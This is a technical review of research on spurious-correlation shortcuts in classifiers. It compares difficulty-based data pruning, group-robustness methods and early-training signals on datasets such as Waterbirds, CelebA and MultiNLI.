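The same rule backfires when the shortcut is strong. Mulchandani and Kim show why with two further versions of CIFAR-10, where they added the line to random images of one class. With the weaker shortcut, the network misclassified 13.76% of the test images with the line, and the training images with the line were spread evenly over the range of difficulty. With the stronger shortcut, the network misclassified 58.0%, and almost all the training images with the line were in the easier half.

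In Waterbirds, the images that conflict with the shortcut tend to score highest, so the rule would delete them first. Fazla and Hashemi found that worst-group accuracy was 28.56% after deleting the 20% of images with the highest EL2N scores, compared with 79.44% after deleting 20% at random. The 959 deleted images could have included all 240 that conflict with the shortcut. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) also reports lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a subset of the easiest images than for a random one, 24.8% against 44.7%.

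Pruning the hardest examples may shift gradually from helpful to harmful, and MultiNLI seems to lie in between. Its easiest quarter contains almost half of the examples with the shortcut, but its hardest quarter still contains 15%, compared with 25% if they were spread evenly. Deleting the hardest examples would therefore remove some that teach the shortcut, along with a disproportionate number that don't contain it. Mulchandani and Kim class MultiNLI as identifiable and do not report the label-free rule's effect on it, which would have helped to show where the rule stops working.

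### Results with group labels

When the shortcut is unidentifiable, Mulchandani and Kim prune the hardest examples, according to their conference slides. When it is identifiable, they prune the hardest examples only from the groups that carry the shortcut associated with their class, and keep the examples that conflict with it.

Applying the changed rule requires knowing which examples carry the shortcut. Other methods infer this from the network's early behaviour, but Mulchandani and Kim use true group labels, which their results table lists as available for both the training and validation sets. Their Waterbirds and MultiNLI results therefore don't show that pruning works when the shortcut is unknown.

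The table below gives the reported worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Last-layer retraining keeps the features of an ordinary network and retrains only its final layer on data in which all groups are equally common.

| Method | Group labels for the training set | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 74.81% (98.10%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.7% (93.3%) | 72.6% (78.6%) |
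| Group DRO | yes | 86.0% (93.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Last-layer retraining | yes | 90.2% (97.0%) | 71.5% (82.5%) |
| Pruning the hardest aligned examples | yes | 90.93% (92.48%) | 75.88% (81.07%) |

Mulchandani and Kim call their results state of the art, which somewhat overstates them. Group DRO is 1.8 points better on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining comes within a point of pruning on the worst group and is 4.5 points better on average. Liu and colleagues also report a higher figure for group DRO on Waterbirds, 91.4%, than the one in this table. Pruning is competitive with methods that use the same information, with the advantage of an ordinary final training run.

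On Waterbirds, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing hard images, because Mulchandani and Kim delete images until the two classes are the same size, which also changes the mix of backgrounds. If they deleted half of the waterbirds on water, about 585 waterbirds would remain. To match that number and keep all 184 landbirds on water, they would keep only about 401 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The share of landbirds on water would then rise from 5% to 31%, whichever landbirds on land they deleted.

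A comparison with random deletion would separate the two effects. Fazla and Hashemi ran the closest one, keeping all the conflicting images and filling the rest of the training set with random aligned ones. Worst-group accuracy was 92.67% when the final set was a tenth of the original and 87.49% when it was a fifth. Their training settings differ from those of Mulchandani and Kim, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that group labels and rebalancing could account for most of the gain on Waterbirds.

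The evidence is better on MultiNLI, where Mulchandani and Kim deleted either the hardest or the easiest 20%, 25% or 33% of the examples with the shortcut. Both change the mix of groups equally, but only deleting the hardest improved worst-group accuracy. Difficulty therefore matters here even when the method has group labels.

### The epoch and the share to prune

Mulchandani and Kim state that they did no hyperparameter tuning. This would be an advantage, because methods such as Just Train Twice lose much of their benefit without a labelled validation set. However, their rule still requires someone to choose the scoring epoch and the share of images to delete, and both vary a great deal between their experiments.

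| Dataset | Scoring epoch | Epochs in the full run | Shares deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (glasses) | 10 | 25 | 10–97% |
| Hard ImageNet | 1 | 50 | 4–20% |
| Waterbirds | 1 | 100 | 25–75%, before balancing classes |
| MultiNLI | 5 | 20 | 20–33% |

The scoring epoch comes 1% of the way through training on Waterbirds and 40% of the way through on CelebA. Mulchandani and Kim give no rule for choosing it. Three of the datasets use the same pretrained ResNet-50 with the same learning rate, so the network and learning rate alone can't explain why CelebA needs ten epochs and the others need one. The number of training steps in an epoch differs between datasets, which may account for some of the difference.

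Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tests the network after training has finished, so there is no epoch to choose. The method applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and records which predictions change, because predictions change more easily on images that conflict with the shortcut. Rebalancing the training set with these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method may not help with the glasses, though, because it detects images that the network had to fit individually when the shortcut gave the wrong label, and the network can recognise most men without glasses by their faces.

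The share of examples deleted also matters. Mulchandani and Kim say their method works over a wide range of shares, but the Waterbirds and MultiNLI results that support this come from experiments with group labels. Without group labels, deleting too little leaves some harmful images in place, and deleting too much removes images the network needs. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't measure accuracy on the worst group, so they have no direct way to find a good share.

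They also have to decide whether the label-free rule is safe to use. In the NC State press release, Kim suggests that people who see poor performance but don't know the cause could use the technique to check for a shortcut and fix it, but the published experiments don't show how. In the eyeglasses task, removing the harmful images barely changed overall accuracy, so a user looking only at that number would miss the improvement.

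The harm could be nearly as hard to see when the shortcut is strong. When Fazla and Hashemi deleted the hardest fifth of Waterbirds instead of a random fifth, average accuracy fell by only three points, from 97.83% to 94.81%, but worst-group accuracy fell by 51 points. A user could mistake the three-point loss for the normal effect of training on less data. They would need test images of birds on the wrong backgrounds to discover the larger loss.

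## Pruning when the shortcut is strong

Because early loss on Waterbirds mostly reflects the background, keeping the easiest images discards the ones that conflict with the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on a tenth of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 39.88% when they kept the images with the lowest EL2N scores (the easiest), 62.15% when they chose images at random, and 88.13% when they kept those with the highest scores.

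This suggests keeping the hardest images whenever the shortcut is strong. But on MetaShift, the hardest tenth did much worse than a random tenth.

### Ten datasets

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. They scored every training example in eight image datasets and two text datasets, all with known shortcuts, in five ways. Three of the scores come from a network trained on the dataset: EL2N, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the number of times the network learns an example and then gets it wrong again. The other two use a pretrained network's features to measure an example's distance from the nearest cluster of examples or from the centre of its class.

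For each score, they tested keeping the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median, or a sample spread over the whole range, and compared each choice with a random selection. They took equal numbers from each class where possible and trained every final network for the same number of steps.

EL2N and entropy ranked conflicting examples well above chance on all five datasets in the main comparison. The scores based on pretrained features did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets, so Dharmasiri and colleagues consider them less likely to make a shortcut worse by accident. In their own Waterbirds results, however, keeping the tenth of images nearest to a cluster centre gave lower worst-group accuracy (23.9%) than keeping the easiest tenth by EL2N (29.1%).

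The table shows worst-group accuracy for seven of the datasets, with examples chosen using EL2N. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled toxic or neutral, and its shortcut is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims. In this version of UrbanCars, the only shortcut is the second object.

| Dataset | Easiest 40% | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
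|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.0 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 87.9 |
| Waterbirds | 30.2 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 29.1 | 40.5 | 68.5 |
| UrbanCars (object) | 49.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| MetaShift | 58.6 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 11.4 |
| CelebA (hair) | 79.0 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 41.7 |
| CivilComments | 43.2 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 34.8 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| MultiNLI | 46.0 | 60.5 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 7.7 |

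Training on the easiest 40% of examples gave worse results than training on a random 40% on nine of the ten datasets, which is strong evidence against keeping easy examples. The evidence for keeping hard examples is weaker. They gave better results than random ones on six datasets, equal results on one and worse results on three, including both text datasets.

CelebA is the exception to the first pattern, probably because of its class sizes. The training set has about 24,000 blond people, fewer than half of the 65,000 images in a 40% subset, so all of them are kept and the score only affects which dark-haired people are kept. The hardest of these may look almost blond. Training on them would make the network less likely to label anyone blond, which would lower accuracy on blond men, usually the worst group.

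### Less biased data, worse classifiers

To measure how strong the shortcut is in a set of examples, Dharmasiri and colleagues define a bias level:

bias level = max P(shortcut | class) / P(shortcut)

The maximum is over all combinations of class and shortcut. A bias level of 1 means the shortcut doesn't predict the class. In the full Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all images have a water background, so the level is 3.67. With two classes of equal size the level cannot exceed 2, so a class-balanced subset of Waterbirds has a level of about 1.9 even if the background still matches the bird 95% of the time.

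In UrbanCars, the easiest tenth had a bias level of 2.0, a random tenth 1.92 and the hardest tenth 1.54. If the two classes have the same mix of objects, these levels mean that the object matches the car in 100%, 96% and 77% of the images. The hardest images are much less biased, yet training on them gave a worst-group accuracy only 4.8 points higher than training on the random tenth.

Worst-group accuracy can also change when the bias level barely does. Every rule for selecting a tenth of UrbanCars by distance from the nearest cluster gave a bias level of 1.92 or 1.93, but worst-group accuracy ranged from 27.6% with the most distant images to 48.8% with those near the median.

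The largest failures came from small sets of very hard examples. On CivilComments, training on only the hardest tenth gave an average accuracy of 10.0%, far below chance for a two-class task. A likely reason is that the hardest toxic comments look neutral and the hardest neutral ones look toxic, so a network trained only on these would learn the labels the wrong way round. Some of the labels may also be wrong.

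Dharmasiri and colleagues then used group labels to separate difficulty from balance. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they built subsets with the same number of images from each group, so that the bias level stayed the same whether they chose the hardest, the easiest or random images within each group. The hardest images gave comparable or lower worst-group accuracy. A conflicting image is therefore most useful when its core feature is reasonably clear. A network can learn from an ordinary image of a duck in a forest that the background can mislead, but it learns little about ducks if the duck is barely visible.

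Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in some cases where choosing the hardest examples had failed badly, such as the 2% and 5% subsets of Waterbirds. Choosing examples near the median also helped in those cases, but on a 10% subset of Waterbirds it gave 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for choosing the hardest.

For people without group labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest keeping the hardest examples, if the subset is large enough that a network trained on it performs at least as well as one trained on a random subset of the same size. Their results show that this check can fail. When they kept 60% of CivilComments, training on the hardest comments gave higher average accuracy than training on random ones (92.1% against 90.1%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (55.4% against 72.4%). Across the ten datasets, the hardest 60% beat a random 60% on only five.

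### Pruning whole classes

Pruning can also harm some classes much more than others when there is no known shortcut. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, compared several pruning scores on ordinary image datasets and measured the accuracy of the worst class. Dynamic Uncertainty, which scores examples by how much their predicted probability varies during training, gave arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100. But pruning with this score to 10% of the images removed some classes entirely.

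Their remedy sets a quota for each class and prunes at random within it. A network trained briefly on the full dataset provides the accuracy r_k of each class k on a validation set, and the share of the class to keep is

d_k ∝ 1 − r_k

A class with a 40% error rate thus keeps four times as large a share of its images as a class with a 10% error rate. If the formula sets a class's quota higher than the number of images it has, the class keeps all of them and the unused quota goes to the other classes.

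Vysogorets and colleagues motivate the quotas with a model of two classes whose examples lie along a line. One class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. Keeping twice as many examples of the second class as of the first moves this boundary towards the first class and makes both error rates 9.1%.

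Deleting the most typical examples of each class does not have this effect, even though it removes more of the easier class. The examples that determine the boundary lie far from the class centres, so they all remain and the best boundary stays where it was. Random pruning also removes some of the examples near the boundary.

| Training data (CIFAR-100) | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
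|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Half, chosen at random | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Half, with the highest gradient norms | 58.5% | 31.7% |
| Half, random with DRoP quotas | 63.7% | 45.3% |

Class quotas would not remove a shortcut, because random pruning within a class leaves the mix of backgrounds unchanged. On Waterbirds, Vysogorets and colleagues applied the quotas to groups instead. If the quotas were based on the group error rates of Liu and colleagues' ordinary network, and a tenth of the data were kept, the pruned set would contain all 240 conflicting images, plus 92 landbirds on land and 147 waterbirds on water. Water would then appear behind 67% of the landbirds and 72% of the waterbirds, so it would hardly predict the class.

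Vysogorets and colleagues report that this did about as well on the worst group as several methods that are more complicated and use the full dataset. But setting a quota for each group requires a group label for every training image, so DRoP does not help when the shortcut is unknown.

### Scoring the bird and the background separately

Fazla and Hashemi try to avoid using those labels by giving each image two scores, one for the difficulty of its shortcut and one for the difficulty of its core feature. Their method has seven steps.

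1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, set the weight of every image to exp(−ℓ/m), where ℓ is the image's loss and m is the median loss over the training set.
2. Freeze the first network. Train a second one for the full number of epochs, adding the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs before computing the loss.
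3. Average the first network's loss on each image over its epochs to get the shortcut score. Average the second network's own loss in the same way to get the core score.
4. Divide the images into two clusters according to how their loss in the first network changed over time. Images with high shortcut scores count for more in placing the cluster centres.
5. Select images at random from the high-loss cluster, which should contain the conflicting ones, until it runs out or the new dataset is full.
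6. Fill any remaining places from the other cluster using the core score. If the new dataset is at least 40% of the original, take the images with the lowest scores. If it is smaller, sort them into 50 equal bins by score and draw evenly from the bins.
7. Train a final network on the selected images, with an ordinary loss weighted to balance the classes.

Step 1 pushes the first network towards the shortcut. Since ℓ is −log q, where q is the probability of the correct label, the weight equals q^(1/m), where m is the median loss. This has the same form as Sebra's weight, with m in place of a fixed setting. The lower the median loss, the more sharply the weight drops as q decreases. If the median image has q = 0.95, its weight is 0.37, while an image with q = 0.30 has a weight below one billionth. The conflicting images then have almost no influence on the first network.

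Step 2 trains the second network by combining its predictions with the first network's. Suppose the first network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 for a landbird on land and 0.10 for a landbird on water. While the second network still gives both classes equal probability, the combined prediction is the same as the first network's. That prediction falls short of 1 by 0.90 for the image on water and by 0.05 for the image on land, so the image on water has 18 times the effect on training. The second network can reduce the loss on the image on water by learning to recognise the bird.

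To check the two scores, Fazla and Hashemi trained more networks on Waterbirds images that showed only the bird or only the background. They compared the scores with these networks' average losses using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of values are proportional. The shortcut score had a similarity of 0.823 to the losses from backgrounds alone and 0.568 to the losses from birds alone. Because losses are never negative, even unrelated sets of losses would have a similarity well above zero, so the 0.568 doesn't necessarily mean that the shortcut score depends on the bird. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the similarity between those scores and the losses from birds alone was 0.918.

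### Results with a tenth of the data

The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets, averaged over three runs. UrbanCars here has only the background as a shortcut.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 81.15% | 56.61% | 73.15% | 66.00% |
| Lowest EL2N, 10% | 39.88% | 0.00% | 53.47% | 35.60% |
| Highest EL2N, 10% | 88.13% | 52.67% | 35.19% | 28.53% |
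| Random, 10% | 62.15% | 1.82% | 65.97% | 51.07% |
| Conflicting images first, using group labels, 10% | 92.67% | 71.68% | 70.14% | 84.00% |
| Two-score method, 10% | 91.91% | 83.37% | 79.40% | 84.27% |

The two-score method is the only method without group labels that improves on training with the full dataset in all four columns. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 92.83%, about five points lower than with the full dataset, so the network did almost equally well on every group.

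The absolute figures depend heavily on the training settings. For the hardest tenth of Waterbirds by EL2N, Fazla and Hashemi report 88.13% and Dharmasiri and colleagues report 68.5%. For the hardest tenth of Coloured MNIST, they report 52.67% and 87.9% respectively. The learning rates the two papers use on Waterbirds differ by a factor of ten, as do the penalties on large parameters. Both papers still find that the hardest tenth beats a random tenth on these two datasets and does much worse on MetaShift.

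Fazla and Hashemi tested D2, an existing algorithm that uses EL2N to select images but avoids choosing many similar ones. With similarity measured by CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, D2 reached 90.39% on Waterbirds and 78.01% on MetaShift, both close to the two-score method's results. But it reached only 28.18% on Coloured MNIST and 58.40% on UrbanCars.

The core score's contribution is less clear. A tenth of Waterbirds is 479 images, so if the clustering works, the 240 conflicting images fill half of the places. The method then draws evenly across the range of core scores, which is close to drawing at random. When Fazla and Hashemi replaced the clusters with true group labels, the method reached 92.06%, slightly below the 92.67% from filling the remaining places at random. Nearly all of the benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes from finding the conflicting images.

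The core score seems to matter more on Coloured MNIST, where Fazla and Hashemi turned off the bins and selected the aligned digits with the lowest scores. With true group labels, this gave 88.26%, compared with 71.68% for random aligned digits, although the second figure varied widely between runs. Mulchandani and Kim also remove aligned examples with a hard core feature when they have group labels.

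The improvement shrinks as more data is kept. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.63% with 40% of the images and 83.71% with 80%. This is unavoidable because only 240 images conflict with the shortcut. They make up half of a 480-image subset but 6% of a subset that keeps 80% of the data. When a shortcut is this strong, pruning can weaken it substantially only by deleting most of the data.

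Users also have to choose what share of the examples to keep, and the best share differs between datasets. On MetaShift, keeping 40% gave the highest accuracy, 82.64%. Fazla and Hashemi use no group labels for training or validation. However, they leave the share to the user and take their training settings from earlier work, which may have tuned them with group labels.

The method trains two networks to score the images, so it loses the compute savings expected from early scoring. The first network takes little compute to train, but the second trains for the full number of epochs, so scoring takes about 1.1 times as much compute as an ordinary training run. The final network also trains for as many steps as it would on the full dataset, even though it has a tenth of the images. Reusing the selected images to train several networks could spread the scoring compute across them. Training on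 images selected with a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 9.97 points for a ResNet-101 and by 15.81 points for a DenseNet-121, a different type of network.

### Sexist language

In one study of text, removing hard examples that conflict with the shortcut improved the classifier, which appears to contradict the Waterbirds results. Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, trained BERT on 9,541 texts, 1,269 of them sexist, to detect sexism. They used a method that infers grammatical patterns to find phrases associated with the sexist class, such as "women should" and "than men".

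These phrases affected EL2N scores much as backgrounds do in Waterbirds. Sexist texts containing them were slightly easier than sexist texts in general, averaging 0.74 against 0.79. Non-sexist texts containing them, which conflict with the shortcut, were harder than non-sexist texts in general, averaging 0.30 against 0.13. Many of the hardest non-sexist texts were sexist sentences that someone had edited slightly to remove the sexism but keep the gendered words.

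Bandyopadhyay and colleagues then removed different parts of the training data and tested the classifier on held-out texts from the same dataset and on two other sexism datasets, EXIST and EDOS. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights both classes equally.

| Texts removed | Same dataset | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
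| 15%, at random | 69.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 |
| 15%, easiest non-sexist | 73.6 | 41.1 | 53.6 |
| 15%, hardest non-sexist | 78.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| 15%, hardest of both classes | 78.4 | 51.6 | 60.9 |
| 30%, easiest sexist and hardest non-sexist | 78.2 | 58.2 | 61.4 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that slightly edited sentences are poor training examples and that removing them separates the classes more clearly. Class imbalance is another possible explanation. A classifier that never labelled a post sexist would score about 34 on EXIST, so the original classifier, at 40.5, was probably missing most of the sexist posts. Removing non-sexist texts that resemble sexist ones would make the classifier more likely to label posts sexist, whether or not it relied on the phrases.

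The results with more pruning fit this explanation. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues removed 60% of the data, taking the hardest non-sexist texts, the score was still 56.3 on EXIST but fell to 36.2 on EDOS. Nearly half of the posts in EXIST are sexist, compared with about a quarter in EDOS, so a classifier that labels too many posts sexist would lose more points on EDOS.

Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether the classifier relies less on the phrases. If "women should" is common in sexist posts in all three datasets, a classifier could rely on it more and still score higher. Measuring accuracy on non-sexist posts that contain the phrases would show whether pruning had weakened or strengthened the shortcut.

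## How well early signals predict later reliance

An early score can pick out the wrong examples, or it can pick out the right examples for a shortcut that the finished network would not have relied on anyway, like the line in easy photographs that Mulchandani and Kim's network learned early and later dropped. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish these failures, because it also depends on what a method does with the examples it finds. Group labels are needed to check whether the score picked the right examples. Checking whether the network would have kept relying on the shortcut requires training an ordinary network to the end and measuring what it relies on, which few studies of early scores have done.

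### Finding the conflicting examples

Yang and colleagues compared the groups that SPARE infers with those of Just Train Twice and EIIL. EIIL, which Creager and colleagues published in 2021, also starts from a briefly trained network. It searches for the two-way split of the training set across which the relation between the network's outputs and the labels differs most. Just Train Twice and EIIL both grouped many conflicting examples with the aligned ones, where they get too little weight. SPARE did this much less often, and put only a small fraction of the aligned examples in the conflicting groups.

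Clusters can be impure, as SPARE's large λ suggests, even when the error rate is low. On Waterbirds, misplacing 10% of the landbirds on land would add 350 aligned images to a cluster with at most 184 conflicting ones.

On Restricted ImageNet, SPARE found 92.8% of the conflicting images, Just Train Twice 82.6% and EIIL 78.8%, but the comparison favours SPARE. Nobody had annotated a shortcut in the dataset, so Yang and colleagues noticed from SPARE's clusters that the network associated green leaves with insects, then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog pictures by hand. All three methods were therefore tested on a shortcut that SPARE had already found. SPARE also selected more images. Its smaller insect cluster held 7,026 of the 26,000 insects, while EIIL's smaller part held 4,888, and a larger selection will usually catch more conflicting images whatever its quality.

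Cluster size was a poor guide in some of the other classes. For frogs, turtles, crabs and cats, SPARE would sample images from the larger of its two clusters less often, even though the network got most of those images wrong.

The methods also group examples by different attributes. For CelebA, Yang and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely each method's groups match the attributes that people annotated in the photographs. Cramér's V is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The groups from Just Train Twice and EIIL mainly followed hair colour, which is the class, while SPARE's mainly followed gender, which is the shortcut.

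Class imbalance probably explains this. Only 15% of the people in the training set are blond, so a briefly trained network tends to classify everyone as dark-haired, and the people it misclassifies are mostly blond women. Giving them more weight corrects the class imbalance more than it weakens the shortcut. SPARE avoids the problem by clustering each class separately.

The CelebA result is weaker evidence about reliance than it looks. On this dataset, SPARE clusters the features that feed the last layer instead of the network's outputs, because Yang and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy that way. A network pretrained on photographs can represent the difference between men and women without using it to predict hair colour, so clusters of its features may reflect distinctions that its predictions don't depend on.

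Better groups also account for only part of SPARE's lead in accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 83.1% for Just Train Twice with its own error set and 91.6% for SPARE with its own sampling. Applying Just Train Twice's copying step to SPARE's groups gave 86.2%. Of the 8.5 points between the two methods, 3.1 therefore came from the groups and 5.4 from the sampling. The 3.1-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

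### Wrong labels that look like conflicting examples

A mislabelled aligned image, such as a duck on a lake labelled as a landbird, can have the same high loss as a conflicting image. Aligned images greatly outnumber conflicting ones, so even a modest error rate produces more mislabelled aligned images than conflicting images.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how several methods perform when 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random. The second column below, derived from the group sizes, gives the share of correctly labelled images among those whose label disagrees with their background. The other columns give worst-group accuracy. The Just Train Twice figures come from an earlier paper by Oh and colleagues.

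| Labels flipped | Correctly labelled, among images that look conflicting | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Label correction (KNN-RAD) | Optimal transport (POTER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 of 240 | 84.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 216 of 672 | 56.5% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 192 of 1,103 | 6.0% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 168 of 1,535 | 2.7% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

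An accuracy of 2.7% on a two-class task means that the network has learned the wrong answer for some group. The copying step can cause this. With 30% of labels flipped, about 1,049 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird". If they all enter the error set and the method copies each one 100 times, they outnumber the correctly labelled landbirds on land by 43 to 1, and the second network learns to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds.

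This comparison does not include SPARE. Yang and colleagues argue that SPARE gives outliers less extra weight than EIIL does because its clusters are closer in size, which should reduce the damage. It would not remove the cause, because with 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect split of the "waterbird" class by background would put 350 mislabelled landbirds in the same cluster as 50 real waterbirds on land.

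Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, chooses its weights by comparing the training images with a reference set of validation images, rather than by using the loss. The conflicting groups are much more common in the reference set. The comparison uses optimal transport, which here matches images across the two sets so that the total squared distance between their features is as small as possible. The features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and images can be matched only if they have the same label.

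The calculation gives every training image a number f_i, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. The method then sets

w_i ∝ exp(−f_i / τ)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" resembles none of the reference waterbirds closely, so it gets a high f_i and a low weight. A typical waterbird on water also gets a low weight, because the training set has too many images like it. On the clean data, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land, where 1 is the weight under ordinary training.

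POTER's results show that the images contain the information needed to separate wrong labels from conflicting examples, even though the loss doesn't distinguish the two. However, POTER is not an early method, and it needs validation images with correct labels.

Labelling errors can also hide conflicting examples. Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping labels only in the small groups. With 60% of those labels flipped, 110 of the 184 landbirds on water are labelled "waterbird", which matches their background. A network that relies on the background would fit these images easily, so an early score would group them with the aligned images. Jo and colleagues didn't test an early score here. Worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5% with KNN-RAD, which corrects each label using similar images, but was 78.3% with POTER.

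### Layers that reveal an easy shortcut

Even if a score finds the right examples early in training, it can't by itself establish whether the finished network relies on the shortcut. Yang and colleagues provide one piece of evidence that early reliance can last. On Restricted ImageNet, they used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and found that the network still relied on green leaves at the end of training.

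In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), Murali, Puli and colleagues looked inside the network for signs of a harmful shortcut. They used prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how many layers a network needs to classify an image.

1. Run a sample of training images through the network and store their features at every layer.
2. At each layer, classify the image of interest by a vote of its 29 nearest neighbours among the stored images.
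3. Find the first layer after which the result of the vote no longer changes. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

In symbols, with f_k(x) for the vote at layer k,

PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for every i > k }

A partly trained network may not yet produce a clear answer, so Murali and colleagues leave the depth undefined if the vote is nearly tied at any of the last three layers.

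The average depth over a dataset measures how easy a feature is to learn, independently of the damage a shortcut does. The swapping experiments of Nam and colleagues had no such measure. To test it, Murali and colleagues placed one picture above another, with the bottom one as the core feature and the top one as a shortcut that always matched the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs and tested it with the top half blanked out.

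| Core feature (average depth) | Shortcut (average depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.48% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
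| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

A deeper shortcut did almost no harm, while a much shallower one reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The last row is the most informative for forecasting because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs. Depending on the random seed, some networks learned the digit and others the patch. When a shortcut is only slightly easier than the task, no measurement of the dataset alone can predict what a particular network will rely on.

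Murali and colleagues then followed the depths during training on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. After the first epoch, many images already had depths in two peaks, around layers 4 and 40 of a 121-layer network. These peaks stayed nearly the same size for the rest of training, while a peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. Grad-CAM showed that the early layers were responding to chest drains and other irrelevant marks.

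The finished network did rely on the drains. Murali and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 when the patients with the condition had a drain and 0.74 when they didn't, using the same healthy group for both comparisons. In several other datasets, including one that pairs cows with grass and birds with water, a suspicious peak in the first layers was visible by epoch 2.

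This is good evidence that a harmful shortcut can produce an early signal that persists, but the signal has not been tested as a forecast. Murali and colleagues chose datasets with shortcuts that they already knew about or had planted, and they give no threshold for calling a peak suspicious and no false alarm rate. A low depth is also normal for an easy task, as the MNIST digits show, so a peak at layer 4 looks wrong only to someone who already knows that detecting a collapsed lung is difficult.

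### Forecasting when the damage will appear

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tested a forecast. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in the top left corner that always matched the label. Monin trained many copies of a small convolutional network with different random seeds and measured accuracy after every step on images with and without the pixel.

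Many of these networks didn't learn the shortcut first. The two accuracies rose together for some time before a gap opened between them. The theory of the first training steps makes this plausible, because one pixel has a tiny magnitude compared with a whole digit, even if it predicts the label perfectly. In such a run, an early score could be computed before the network relies on the shortcut.

The forecast uses only what an ordinary training run shows.

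1. At every step, record nine quantities: the loss and accuracy on the current batch, the size of the gradient and of the parameters, how far the parameters have moved since the last step and since the start, the network's average confidence, its confidence when correct, and the entropy of its predictions.
2. Summarise each quantity over the last 100 steps by its current value, mean, standard deviation and slope, which gives 36 numbers.
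3. Feed these to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that lasting damage will begin within the next 200 steps.

Monin dates the start of the damage to the first step where the gap exceeds five percentage points, provided it also does so in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. Monin uses the clean images to define this event and to help select the runs, but never as input to the logistic regression.

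Half of the test cases came from the last 200 steps before the damage and half from earlier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The forecast was right in 74% of cases on runs held out from the original set, and in 72% and 71% on two new sets of runs. A forecast based only on the number of steps did no better than guessing. When the forecast used only current values, without recent history, its accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%.

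History mattered even more for false warnings. In runs where the damage never appeared, the full forecast gave a warning at about 3% of steps, compared with 75% to 82% for current values alone. That is still high for an alarm someone has to act on. A full run of 12,000 steps would average about 350 false warnings, although they might cluster or occur mostly in a few runs. Two of the three estimates are also based on only six and ten undamaged runs.

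Monin then applied the same forecast, without retraining it, to a small fully connected network.

| Quantities used | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy | 66% | 65% |
| Parameters and gradients | 65% | 38% |

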